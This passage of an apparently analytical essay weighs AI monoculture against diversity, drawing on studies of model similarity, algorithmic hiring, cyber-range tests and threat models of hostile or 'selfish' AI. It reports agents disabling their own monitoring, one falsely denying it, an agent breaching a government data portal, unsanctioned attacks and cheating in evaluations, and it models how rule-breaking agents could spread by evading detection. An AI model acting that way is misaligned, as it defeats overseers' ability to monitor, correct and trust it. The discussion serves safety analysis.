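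When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a collection of iPhone cases. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

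Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause because companies keep their training details secret. They suggest that the companies may share sources of data, or that AI-written text may have entered the training data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studies the effects of training on AI-written text in groups of small models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that a similarity score of 0.8 is less striking than it looks. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though only as a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one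 comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. High scores were two to three times as common as among pairs with different ideas, so the models did produce similar ideas. But much of the apparent likeness came from answering the same request.

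Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the time metaphors did not form two main groups, since 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics they tested with newer models. Some rewordings of the request made answers more varied. When models were told to avoid whatever metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of answers with a clear main idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although fewer answers had a clear main idea.

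Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose it as often as AI models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people online to find out, but they suspected that AI had written most of them and did not report the results as a comparison.

### Alike compared with what

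A similar problem affects the studies of wrong answers. Models with nothing in common may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Goel and colleagues checked whether this explained their trend and found only a slight effect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that question difficulty can change the result completely.

They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. The chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly rises with

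*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*

where *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the question is, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and colleagues applied this to each answer option separately, which also allows for wrong answers that are especially tempting. They then measured how much more the models agreed than their abilities and the difficulty of the questions would predict. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs that had looked strongly alike now looked slightly less alike than independent models would.

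The only evidence of a question's difficulty is how well the models do on it, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it covers will look hard. Likeness is therefore hardest to detect when the models available are most alike. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost independent. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the supposedly hard questions, the likeness among OpenAI's models became visible.

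Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They could not say whether the models on Helm are nearly independent or too similar for the method to work. The evidence was clearer for the mostly open models on Hugging Face. These fell into two clusters that largely matched who had made them, not their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. The researchers concluded that there is at least some monoculture among these models.

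Hard questions can make two models fail together, as hard inputs did with the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Even if a baseline that accounts for difficulty finds no excess likeness between the models, these shared failures are still a safety problem for anyone who relies on one model to catch the other's errors.

The remedy for shared errors depends on their cause. A model trained differently might not have a blind spot that the others share, but adding developers will do little to help with questions that are hard for every existing method.

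Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four wordings of the instructions. The models were similar, but people rarely lost out under every model. A single model's predictions also changed somewhat with the wording.

### Similar code, different methods

People who use models that give similar answers might still produce varied work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) tested this with 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to solve the same problem.

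Many such programs use random numbers, and programmers choose a starting value called a seed so that others can reproduce the results. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42 because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 92% by May 2026.

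Burtch then compared the competitors' programs by their literal text and by an embedding meant to capture their approach. To check that the two measures were different, Burtch wrote test programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. The text measure grouped these programs by naming style, while the embedding grouped them by method. After ChatGPT's release, the text of competitors' programs became steadily more alike, but the variety of their approaches did not change significantly.

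The code was most alike in its routine parts, such as names and the steps for loading and plotting data. The choice of machine-learning methods did not become more uniform. Burtch suggests that programmers tell the AI which method to use but leave the routine parts to it. If so, approaches could also become more alike as people leave more decisions to AI. Competitions with more signs of AI-written code already had slightly more similar approaches, which hints at this. Kaggle also rewards people for doing something different from their competitors, which many jobs do not.

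Similarity in the routine parts of programs can still matter for safety, because one shared component can bring down otherwise different systems, as CrowdStrike's update did. If programmers accept whatever the AI suggests, many may end up with the same random seed of 42, which is harmless, but the same habit could spread a component with a security flaw.

### Different conduct

None of these studies measures whether models behave equally well. Two models could give the same wrong answers but differ greatly in how often they cheat on a task, for instance by faking a test result. The reader who answered Hubinger thought fine-tuning could produce such differences, and the similarity of models' answers doesn't show whether it does.

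How well one model can check another depends on how honest the checker is as well as how differently it behaves. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of tasks, a second on 50% and a third on 60%. If the first and third cheated independently, they would both cheat on 0.6% of tasks, and however alike they were, the overlap could not exceed 1%, because the first cheats on only 1%. If the second and third cheated independently, they would both cheat on 30% of tasks, but the overlap would be 50% if the second cheated only where the third did.

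### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Likeness can do harm even without a major failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a group can make worse decisions when its members all adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the ones they used before.

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one available to both. The firms' own algorithms make mistakes independently of each other.

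Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The correct ranking is the most likely, and other rankings become less likely with each swap of adjacent candidates needed to reach them. Each swap multiplies the probability by 0.5 with a firm's own algorithm and by 0.46 with the shared one. A firm's own algorithm then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time.

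| What the firms use | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Each its own algorithm | 6.21 for both |
| One its own, one the shared algorithm | 6.14 for the first, 6.38 for the second |
| Both the shared algorithm | 6.18 for both |

A firm always gains by switching to the shared algorithm. The average quality of its employees rises from 6.21 to 6.38 if its rival has not switched, and from 6.14 to 6.18 if its rival has. But when both switch, both end up with slightly worse employees than they had at the start.

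This happens because separate algorithms give the firms two chances to spot the best candidate. If the shared algorithm ranks that person last, neither firm will hire them. Both firms miss the best candidate 11.6% of the time with separate algorithms and 12.7% of the time with the shared one.

The loss in this example is less than 1%, and it depends on the shared algorithm being only slightly better. If it put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%, both firms would gain by sharing it. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work showing that, when firms are free to choose their algorithms, the average result is always at least half as good as the best possible result and is usually much closer to the best.

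### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of exclusion best explains their warning about the comparison with farming. Critics of shared algorithms fear that a person whom one firm rejects will be rejected everywhere, but if the top candidate takes a job at the first firm, the next firm will hire the runner-up, even if it uses the same ranking. Firms that share an algorithm therefore still fill all their jobs, whereas a field planted with one variety can lose its whole harvest.

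Suppose two firms use algorithms to rank three candidates, A, B and C, and each hires one, with Firm 1 choosing first. With no information about the algorithms, every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, C is left without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, a chance of one in three.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C gets no job if Firm 1 ranks someone else first, which happens in four of its six possible rankings, and Firm 2 ranks C below the other remaining candidate, which happens in three of its six. C therefore gets no job in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, again one in three.

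Using two algorithms doesn't make C safer, because there are still two jobs for three people and someone will always miss out. Both algorithms rank C last in only four of the 36 pairs of rankings, but C can also lose after coming second in both, if Firm 1 prefers A and Firm 2 prefers B.

Separate algorithms don't necessarily spread bad luck more evenly over time than a shared one. If two firms each hire their top candidate, and Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

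The result changes if people know more about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks all the members of some group at the bottom, sharing one will shut a group out, while using several with different biases might not. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one cannot shut out a whole group, but using several still could. A single algorithm is also easier to inspect for discrimination.

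Kim and colleagues found a different result for interviews in a simulation where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would be expected to get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Likeness can shut people out of interviews because several firms can interview the same person, so the number of different people who get one is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan reply to this kind of worry that an interview is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

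### One algorithm made from many

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several separate algorithms, like those of the two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, together hold more information than any one of them. But a single algorithm can be made to hold the same information, at the very least by running all the separate algorithms and copying their joint decision.

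A combined algorithm can often do better than separate ones by averaging their estimates. In one simulation, each firm estimates every candidate's value with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If ten firms' errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. The combined algorithm therefore bases every choice on ten estimates instead of one. In the simulations, firms using the combined algorithm hired the best people, firms using separate algorithms came a close second, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm were further behind.

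Averaging helps less if the algorithms make the same mistakes. If the ten firms' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for average harvests gives an error of 0.37 for the average instead of 0.16. Separate algorithms also lose much of their advantage, so likeness among today's models weakens the case for both approaches. Building the combined algorithm may also be impractical, since someone would have to collect every firm's data and pay for every model.

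A shared algorithm can also stop people from discovering better options. If a good restaurant gives its first few customers bad meals, an app that always recommends the place with the best record may never send anyone there again. With several apps that don't share their data, the restaurant gets several chances. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, such separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two options. However, many platforms deliberately try options that look worse, and firms that share a hiring algorithm have to try candidates further down the list because they can't all hire the first.

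### From hiring to catastrophe

The argument about exclusion does not carry over to catastrophes, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. If one firm overlooks a good candidate, another can hire them, and whoever would otherwise have had that job loses out. When an AI system shuts down a hospital, no other hospital gets a working system as a result. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, and they accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people from prizes such as film awards, since one actor can win them all.

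The argument for combining algorithms carries over better, but whether combining them is wise depends on which failures matter. Suppose five hospitals can either each use a different model that fails 10% of the time or all follow the majority vote of the five models. The table shows the results for models that fail independently and for models that succeed or fail as a group half of the time.

| Models | Arrangement | A given hospital fails | At least one fails | All five fail |
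|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One per hospital | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Independent | Shared vote | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Half alike | One per hospital | 10% | 25% | 5.0% |
| Half alike | Shared vote | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

If the models are independent, the vote prevents most failures but makes it hundreds of times more likely that every hospital fails at once. If they are half alike, the vote still prevents nearly half of the failures and raises the chance that all five fail only from 5.0% to 5.4%. Keeping the models separate therefore protects against a joint collapse only if they differ, and combining models that are already alike loses very little of that protection. A fault in the software that counts the votes could also affect every hospital, a new danger that the table leaves out.

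Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the harm from a shared algorithm, because a firm that looks for different information can hire good people its rivals overlooked. The incentive to differ is much weaker when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the benefit of one hospital's unusual model would go to other hospitals and their patients.

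## Whether a varied population of AI systems would contain a dangerous one

When one hospital's AI model fails, hospitals that use other models can carry on, provided the faulty model does not interfere with the others. A blighted potato plant may infect its neighbours, but an AI agent with aims of its own might deliberately look for weaknesses in other models.

### Crop variety or pathogen strain

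Farmers benefit from having many varieties of wheat, but variety among the pathogens that attack it is a danger. Each new strain of wheat rust is another chance that one will overcome the wheat's resistance, so the risk grows with the number of strains, as it does in any system where one failure is enough to cause a disaster.

Some AI failures affect only the people served by the system, like those of a weak crop variety, while others also harm people who rely on different systems. A model that misreads X-rays harms the patients of hospitals that use it. An agent that breaks into other organisations' computers harms people who chose a different system or none at all. The same model may be capable of both, so the comparison with crops has to be made for each kind of failure, not for each developer.

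A hostile AI could also be harder to contain than a pathogen. A fungus gets past a plant's resistance through random mutation, whereas an AI could study the defences first. Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that radiation from a nuclear accident may spread, but it isn't trying to.

A small calculation shows how good containment has to be. Suppose each AI model has an independent 5% chance of turning hostile. If everyone relies on one model and nothing else could stop it, the chance of a general catastrophe is 5%. With ten models, a hostile one is much more likely to appear, but it must also get past the others. If it does so with probability *t*, the chance of a general catastrophe is

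1 − (1 − 0.05*t*)¹⁰

This is below 5% only if *t* is below about 10%. When hostile models are rare, *n* models are safer than one only if a hostile model gets past the others less than about one time in *n*. For two models the limit is one half, as it was for two projects in the earlier exchange about good and bad developers. Adding models may also lower *t*, because there are more defenders, but *t* has to fall at least as fast as the number of models rises to keep the risk from growing.

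### Copying the attacker

Defenders might keep up with a hostile AI by using the same methods. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

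The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

Christiano's version is an unproved assumption needed for an argument by another AI researcher, Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people divide the other 99% among 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, the groups and the AI all end up with equal shares, and people keep 99%. A hostile AI then does limited damage, like one failed farm among a hundred. If the assumption is false, the AI might end up with everything.

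The assumption that people can copy an AI's strategy could fail, because they would need an AI of similar ability that they can trust. It therefore assumes that much of the alignment problem is already solved. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists people's lack of trust in good AI systems among the reasons those systems might fail to stop a bad one.

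Some strategies also work only for whoever uses them first. If a hostile AI suddenly attacks and kills nearly everyone, the survivors gain nothing from being able to copy its strategy. People need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, so they have more to lose than an AI does from a fight that ruins the environment.

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, and that users may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. A hostile AI would not have these limitations. Christiano replied that a good AI would serve what its users would want if they thought it through, such as gaining resources while leaving them in control. Wei Dai suspected that this reply used "what users want" in two senses. An AI that helps with narrow requests is easy to keep safe, and one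 that pursues its users' broad interests can compete, but it is harder to show that one system can be both safe and competitive.

People may also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, and so spend resources that the AI would save. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the rest of the contest. Wei Dai answered that people could still lose much of the future's potential value through a one-time advantage. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

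### Attack and defence on computer networks

Computer security offers the best current evidence on whether defenders can keep up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told AI models to take control of its most sensitive part. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

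Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The test network took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

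The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no person or AI was watching the network for intruders, and an error in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless considers its findings a conservative estimate of what the models can do.

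Nobody was defending the network, so the test did not measure how often a good AI would stop a bad one. But the results show how suddenly an advantage can appear. The older model always failed and the newer ones always succeeded, so a population of AI systems one generation behind a hostile one might offer very little resistance. A company could also use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack its own network first, then close the gaps it finds. At $168 a run, that would cost far less than building the network did.

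Defenders therefore gain a lot from getting the strongest models early. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. More open developers at the frontier would give more defenders good tools, but would also give those tools to attackers sooner.

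HAWK shows what defenders can do with that time. It was a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers, and a candidate to become a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000, one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), which was easy because nobody had deployed it. If the attack had been found a few years later, many organisations might have had to rush to replace their software before attackers used the flaw.

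So far, real attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. The NCSC's 2026 review found that no AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, and even intruders linked to foreign states often got in because an organisation had not installed an available fix. This is encouraging, since defenders already know how to stop such attacks. But the review came out a month before AISI's result, and many organisations had failed to take well-known precautions.

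### Why defenders cannot always do the same

Defenders also have to avoid breaking what they protect. An attacker loses nothing if an AI agent crashes a company's network while trying thousands of things on it, but the company can't let its own agents take that risk. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls this an "inconvenient truth" and thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up with automated attack unless defenders find a different approach. He recommends that they first automate low-risk actions, such as advising a human. The defenders' constraint is a practical exception to strategy-stealing, because attackers can use the same tools more freely.

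The law handicaps defenders in a similar way. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a hostile AI can steal money, take over other people's servers and blackmail anyone useful. A good AI acts for an owner who must obey the law. A private company's AI may have no right to act beyond its clients' computers, and a police AI may have to wait until a crime has taken place in its jurisdiction. Defenders also have advantages, including public trust and open cooperation with the authorities, but these help less if an attack is over within hours.

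The essay also explains why strong defences in most areas may not be enough. Within one area, such as computer security, several layers of defence form an all-must-fail system. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, 0.8% get through all three. But if success in any one area is enough for a takeover, the areas form a one-failure system. An attacker who tries five areas, each defended this well, succeeds in at least one 3.9% of the time. If the defences in one of the five stop only half of attacks, that rises to 52%.

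The essay rates biology as currently giving attackers a strong advantage over defenders, though it calls its ratings speculative. If this rating is right, evidence from computer networks is not enough to show whether a varied population of AI systems would be safe.

### How people noticed misbehaving agents

AI agents have already acted against their developers' wishes outside tests. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

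ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent in their work, but had no satisfying explanation. In a serious incident of its own, AISI found during a routine cyber test that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

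The organisations that ran the agents disclosed these incidents but did not report that a rival's AI had stopped the agents. The incidents therefore give little support to the idea that AI systems already police one another. The limited harm also does not show that containment works against a determined opponent, because an agent that aims to survive would try to avoid notice, while one that is overeager to finish a task has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

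The cases do support having monitors that an agent cannot reach. If an agent can weaken its own developer's monitoring, several monitors on the same system may fail together. A monitor run by someone else is more likely to keep working, which is one advantage of Naam's proposal that companies check each other's models.

Outside evaluators can also reach different conclusions from the developer. AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it gets from someone else. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be correct because the tests differed, so a customer who saw only one would have an incomplete picture.

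Two independent checkers can estimate the total number of incidents, including those they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 incidents and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second checker found a quarter of the first one's incidents, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 60. This works only if the checkers look in different ways. If they tend to notice the same things, they might have 12 incidents in common, and the same calculation would give a total of only 25 even if the true number were 60.

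### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Even if most AI systems in a population are well behaved at first, the others might spread faster. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will favour AI systems that increase their own influence at people's expense. He calls such behaviour selfish, whether or not the system intends it.

His argument rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes. The Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, shows why each condition matters:

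Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's trait value, *w* is the number of copies or successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. It is zero if all individuals have the same trait value or leave the same number of successors. The second term measures how successors differ from their originals, and these differences can cancel the first term.

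Suppose a quarter of AI agents break rules when they can get away with it. Businesses find these agents slightly more profitable, so each leaves 1.2 successors for every one that an honest agent leaves. If successors are exact copies, the second term is zero and the first is 0.0375/1.05, or about 3.6 percentage points. The rule-breakers' share rises from 25% to 28.6% in one generation and to 67% after ten generations, which could pass very quickly for AI agents.

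The first condition, variation, is easy to meet, because different users want agents for different work. Hendrycks compares a varied AI population to a field sown with several kinds of seed and cites Fisher's theorem on how variation speeds up adaptation. Unlike people who want many developers, he treats the AI population as the crop that variety helps survive. If people ever needed to shut down every AI system, a method that would work on identical systems might fail on some members of a varied population.

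AI systems also meet the second condition, retention. Developers copy weights, adapt old models, and reuse training data and designs. Retention requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones, so a company that imitates a competitor's successful agent also passes on that agent's traits.

The third condition is that some variants spread faster than others. Useful agents will attract more users, but so will agents that only appear useful. An agent that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a company has built its daily work around it, will outlast one that is easy to replace. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies adopt such agents and give them more freedom, even if some developers build only considerate ones.

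Hendrycks argues that competition already reduces safety, citing the change from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that even their makers do not fully understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish in the sense most people fear. Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to cover an AI that takes over someone's job, which is very different from one that resists being switched off.

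In his hypothetical story with a happy ending, one trustworthy company's design dominates the market, so the company's intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. He thinks this is very unlikely. Still, a monoculture is the safe case in his argument, because selection has little effect when there are few variants.

### Breeding instead of wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too. They argue that selection favours selfishness when nobody directs it. Breeders, by contrast, have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from having puppies. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

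AI development also differs from evolution in nature in how new versions arise. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and companies borrow ideas from each other, so models don't descend in separate family lines. This gives selection less chance to build up selfish traits gradually.

Commercial competition need not favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe and regulators set strict rules. Nuclear power also became safer as it developed. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and that its makers understand it less well. The comparison with flying is also weak because customers may never find out that an AI agent cheated on their behalf, whereas everyone can see that a plane has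 crashed.

In the earlier example, if people detect and remove a fraction *d* of the rule-breakers in each generation, each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 × (1 − *d*) successors for every one an honest agent leaves. Breeding therefore reduces the trait only if people catch more than a sixth of the rule-breakers. If they catch half, the trait's share falls from 25% to 0.2% in ten generations. But if some rule-breakers are better at hiding and people catch only a tenth of those, they leave 1.08 successors each and spread, while those that are easier to catch disappear.

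Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection, that an AI might pretend to be obedient because it knows how people choose. They answer that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so the objection is circular. The calculation above is not circular in this way, because hiding can spread even if no agent plans it. But the calculation holds only if people keep missing the better-hidden agents for many generations without improving their tests, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no good reason to expect that.

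Domesticated organisms and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armies may want lethal AI. Breeders can also produce harmful traits by accident. Potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous plants, and maize breeders spread a weakness to blight along with Texas cytoplasm. Something similar may be happening with AI, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026. If developers reward models for completing tasks but cannot always tell how the models completed them, they may be unintentionally selecting for cheating.

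Boudry and Friederich say AI systems would be "going feral" if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power. They agree with Hendrycks that this could produce the selfish systems he fears. They add that very intelligent AI systems might instead plan their own development, which would make natural selection matter less but might not make people any safer.

More AI developers mean a wider range of safety standards. One careless developer does limited harm if its dangerous agents stay with the customers who chose them. But if the agents can escape and multiply without human control, every developer has to keep control of its own systems, because a single escaped population could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

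### Obedient systems and a bad outcome

A population of AI systems could also do great harm without containing a selfish or disobedient one. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that buy AI tools to recommend more profitable decisions, and then let the tools replace their managers. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and grow faster than companies that keep people in charge. Their business becomes too fast and complicated for owners or regulators to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

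In Critch's story, a process causes the bad outcome without any single AI taking over. The result would be the same whichever systems took part, because another company would replace any that held back.

Advice that is good for each company can leave all of them worse off. Suppose there are 100 companies, and a certain step earns the company that takes it 1 but does damage that costs every company, including that one, 0.02. Taking the step gains a company 0.98 overall, so an obedient AI will recommend it. If all 100 companies take it, each earns 1 and loses 2, for a net loss of 1. Replacing one company's AI with a better one changes nothing, because the advice was already correct for that company.

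One objection is that a truly obedient AI would warn its owner where this was leading and help the companies negotiate a limit, since an AI that helps to ruin owners who want to live is not serving them well. AI advisers could make such agreements easier to reach and check. But a warning alone would not be enough, because an owner who fully understands the danger still gains 0.98 by taking the step.

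Variety among the AI systems gives no protection here, and testing each model separately would find no fault. Merging the companies would help in the example, because a single owner would bear the full cost of 2 and refuse the step. But that owner would still have no reason to count harm to anyone outside the company.

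## What to vary, and how much

If 100 companies ruin one another by each taking a profitable step, giving them different AI advisers would not save them, but a shared limit on the step would. When the danger is a flaw that every model has, the remedy is to use models that differ. Anyone designing an AI industry, or the rules for one, therefore has to decide which parts should differ and which should be the same.

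The number of developers is only one of these choices. One company can run several different systems, and a hundred companies can sell products that all rely on one model. Variety can come from several layers of AI development, and only some of them require another organisation to build something dangerous.

### Five layers

| What varies | Failure it guards against | Does it add a risky project? |
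|---|---|---|
| Research approaches to alignment | Everyone relies on a method that doesn't work | Not while researchers test it on weak models |
| Training data and methods | All models have the same blind spot | Only if each variant is a new frontier model |
| Models that check other models | A checker misses faults that it shares | Not if the checkers already exist or are weak |
| Organisations | One group hides a fault or abuses its power | Yes for developers, no for auditors |
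| Countries | One government abuses its power or chooses a bad policy | Yes, if the country trains its own frontier models |

Variety in research is probably the safest kind. A team that tries an unusual way of aligning a small model puts nobody at risk if it fails. Testing the method on a frontier model is dangerous, because such a model could do great harm if the method fails. The researchers also need to differ, because people who learned the subject from the same few books may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question.

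Varying the training data can also mean building more frontier models. Each one is another draw from Bostrom's urn of inventions, and so another chance of a catastrophic one, even if the same company trains them all. Smaller, specialised models avoid most of this risk. For example, a hospital could compare a large general model's diagnoses with those of a small model trained only on the hospital's records, and the small model couldn't help anyone plan a cyberattack.

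A checker needs less freedom than the system it checks. A faulty checker that can only read another model's work and report to a person is much more likely to miss something than to cause a disaster itself. But a weak checker may miss what a much stronger model is hiding. A developer that needs a stronger checker can use a competitor's existing model, as Naam proposes, instead of training another.

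Organisations can also add variety without training AI models. Auditors and public laboratories can look for faults that a developer would rather not disclose. They are much less help against a developer that uses its lead to seize power, because they can warn others but have no comparable system of their own. Limiting that kind of power is the main reason to accept another frontier developer and the added risk.

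The same is true of countries. A second country with its own frontier project limits what the first can do with its lead, but it also gives both governments a reason to hurry, and neither can enforce its safety laws on the other. A country that only sends inspectors to a foreign project adds no such danger, but it depends on the host to keep letting them in.

### Counting kinds

A market with three AI models is hardly diverse if one of them has 90% of the users. Ecologists have the same difficulty with a forest in which nearly every tree is an oak, and they often use the Hill-Shannon number to deal with it. If kind *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the total, the number is

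*D* = exp(−Σ *wᵢ* ln *wᵢ*)

This gives the effective number of kinds, meaning how many equally common kinds would be just as diverse. For three models with a third of the users each, the sum is ln 3, so *D* is 3. For shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the sum is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or 0.394, so *D* is 1.48, only about 0.5 higher than if everyone used the same model.

The formula belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. A simple count is at one extreme, and gives three in both cases. Another Hill number is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model. For the uneven market this is 1/(0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 1.23. The choice of measure should depend on the danger. How fast a computer worm spreads depends mostly on the common kinds, but a simple count is a better guide to whether anything unusual would survive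 to replace them.

All these measures treat the kinds as completely different from one another, so the result depends on what counts as a kind. If two of three equally popular products are adapted from one underlying model, the effective number of products is three, but the effective number of underlying models is only 1.89. American maize in 1970 would have scored much higher for diversity of hybrids than for diversity of cytoplasm, and only the cytoplasm score would have shown the risk of the epidemic.

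### Dividing the data among more models

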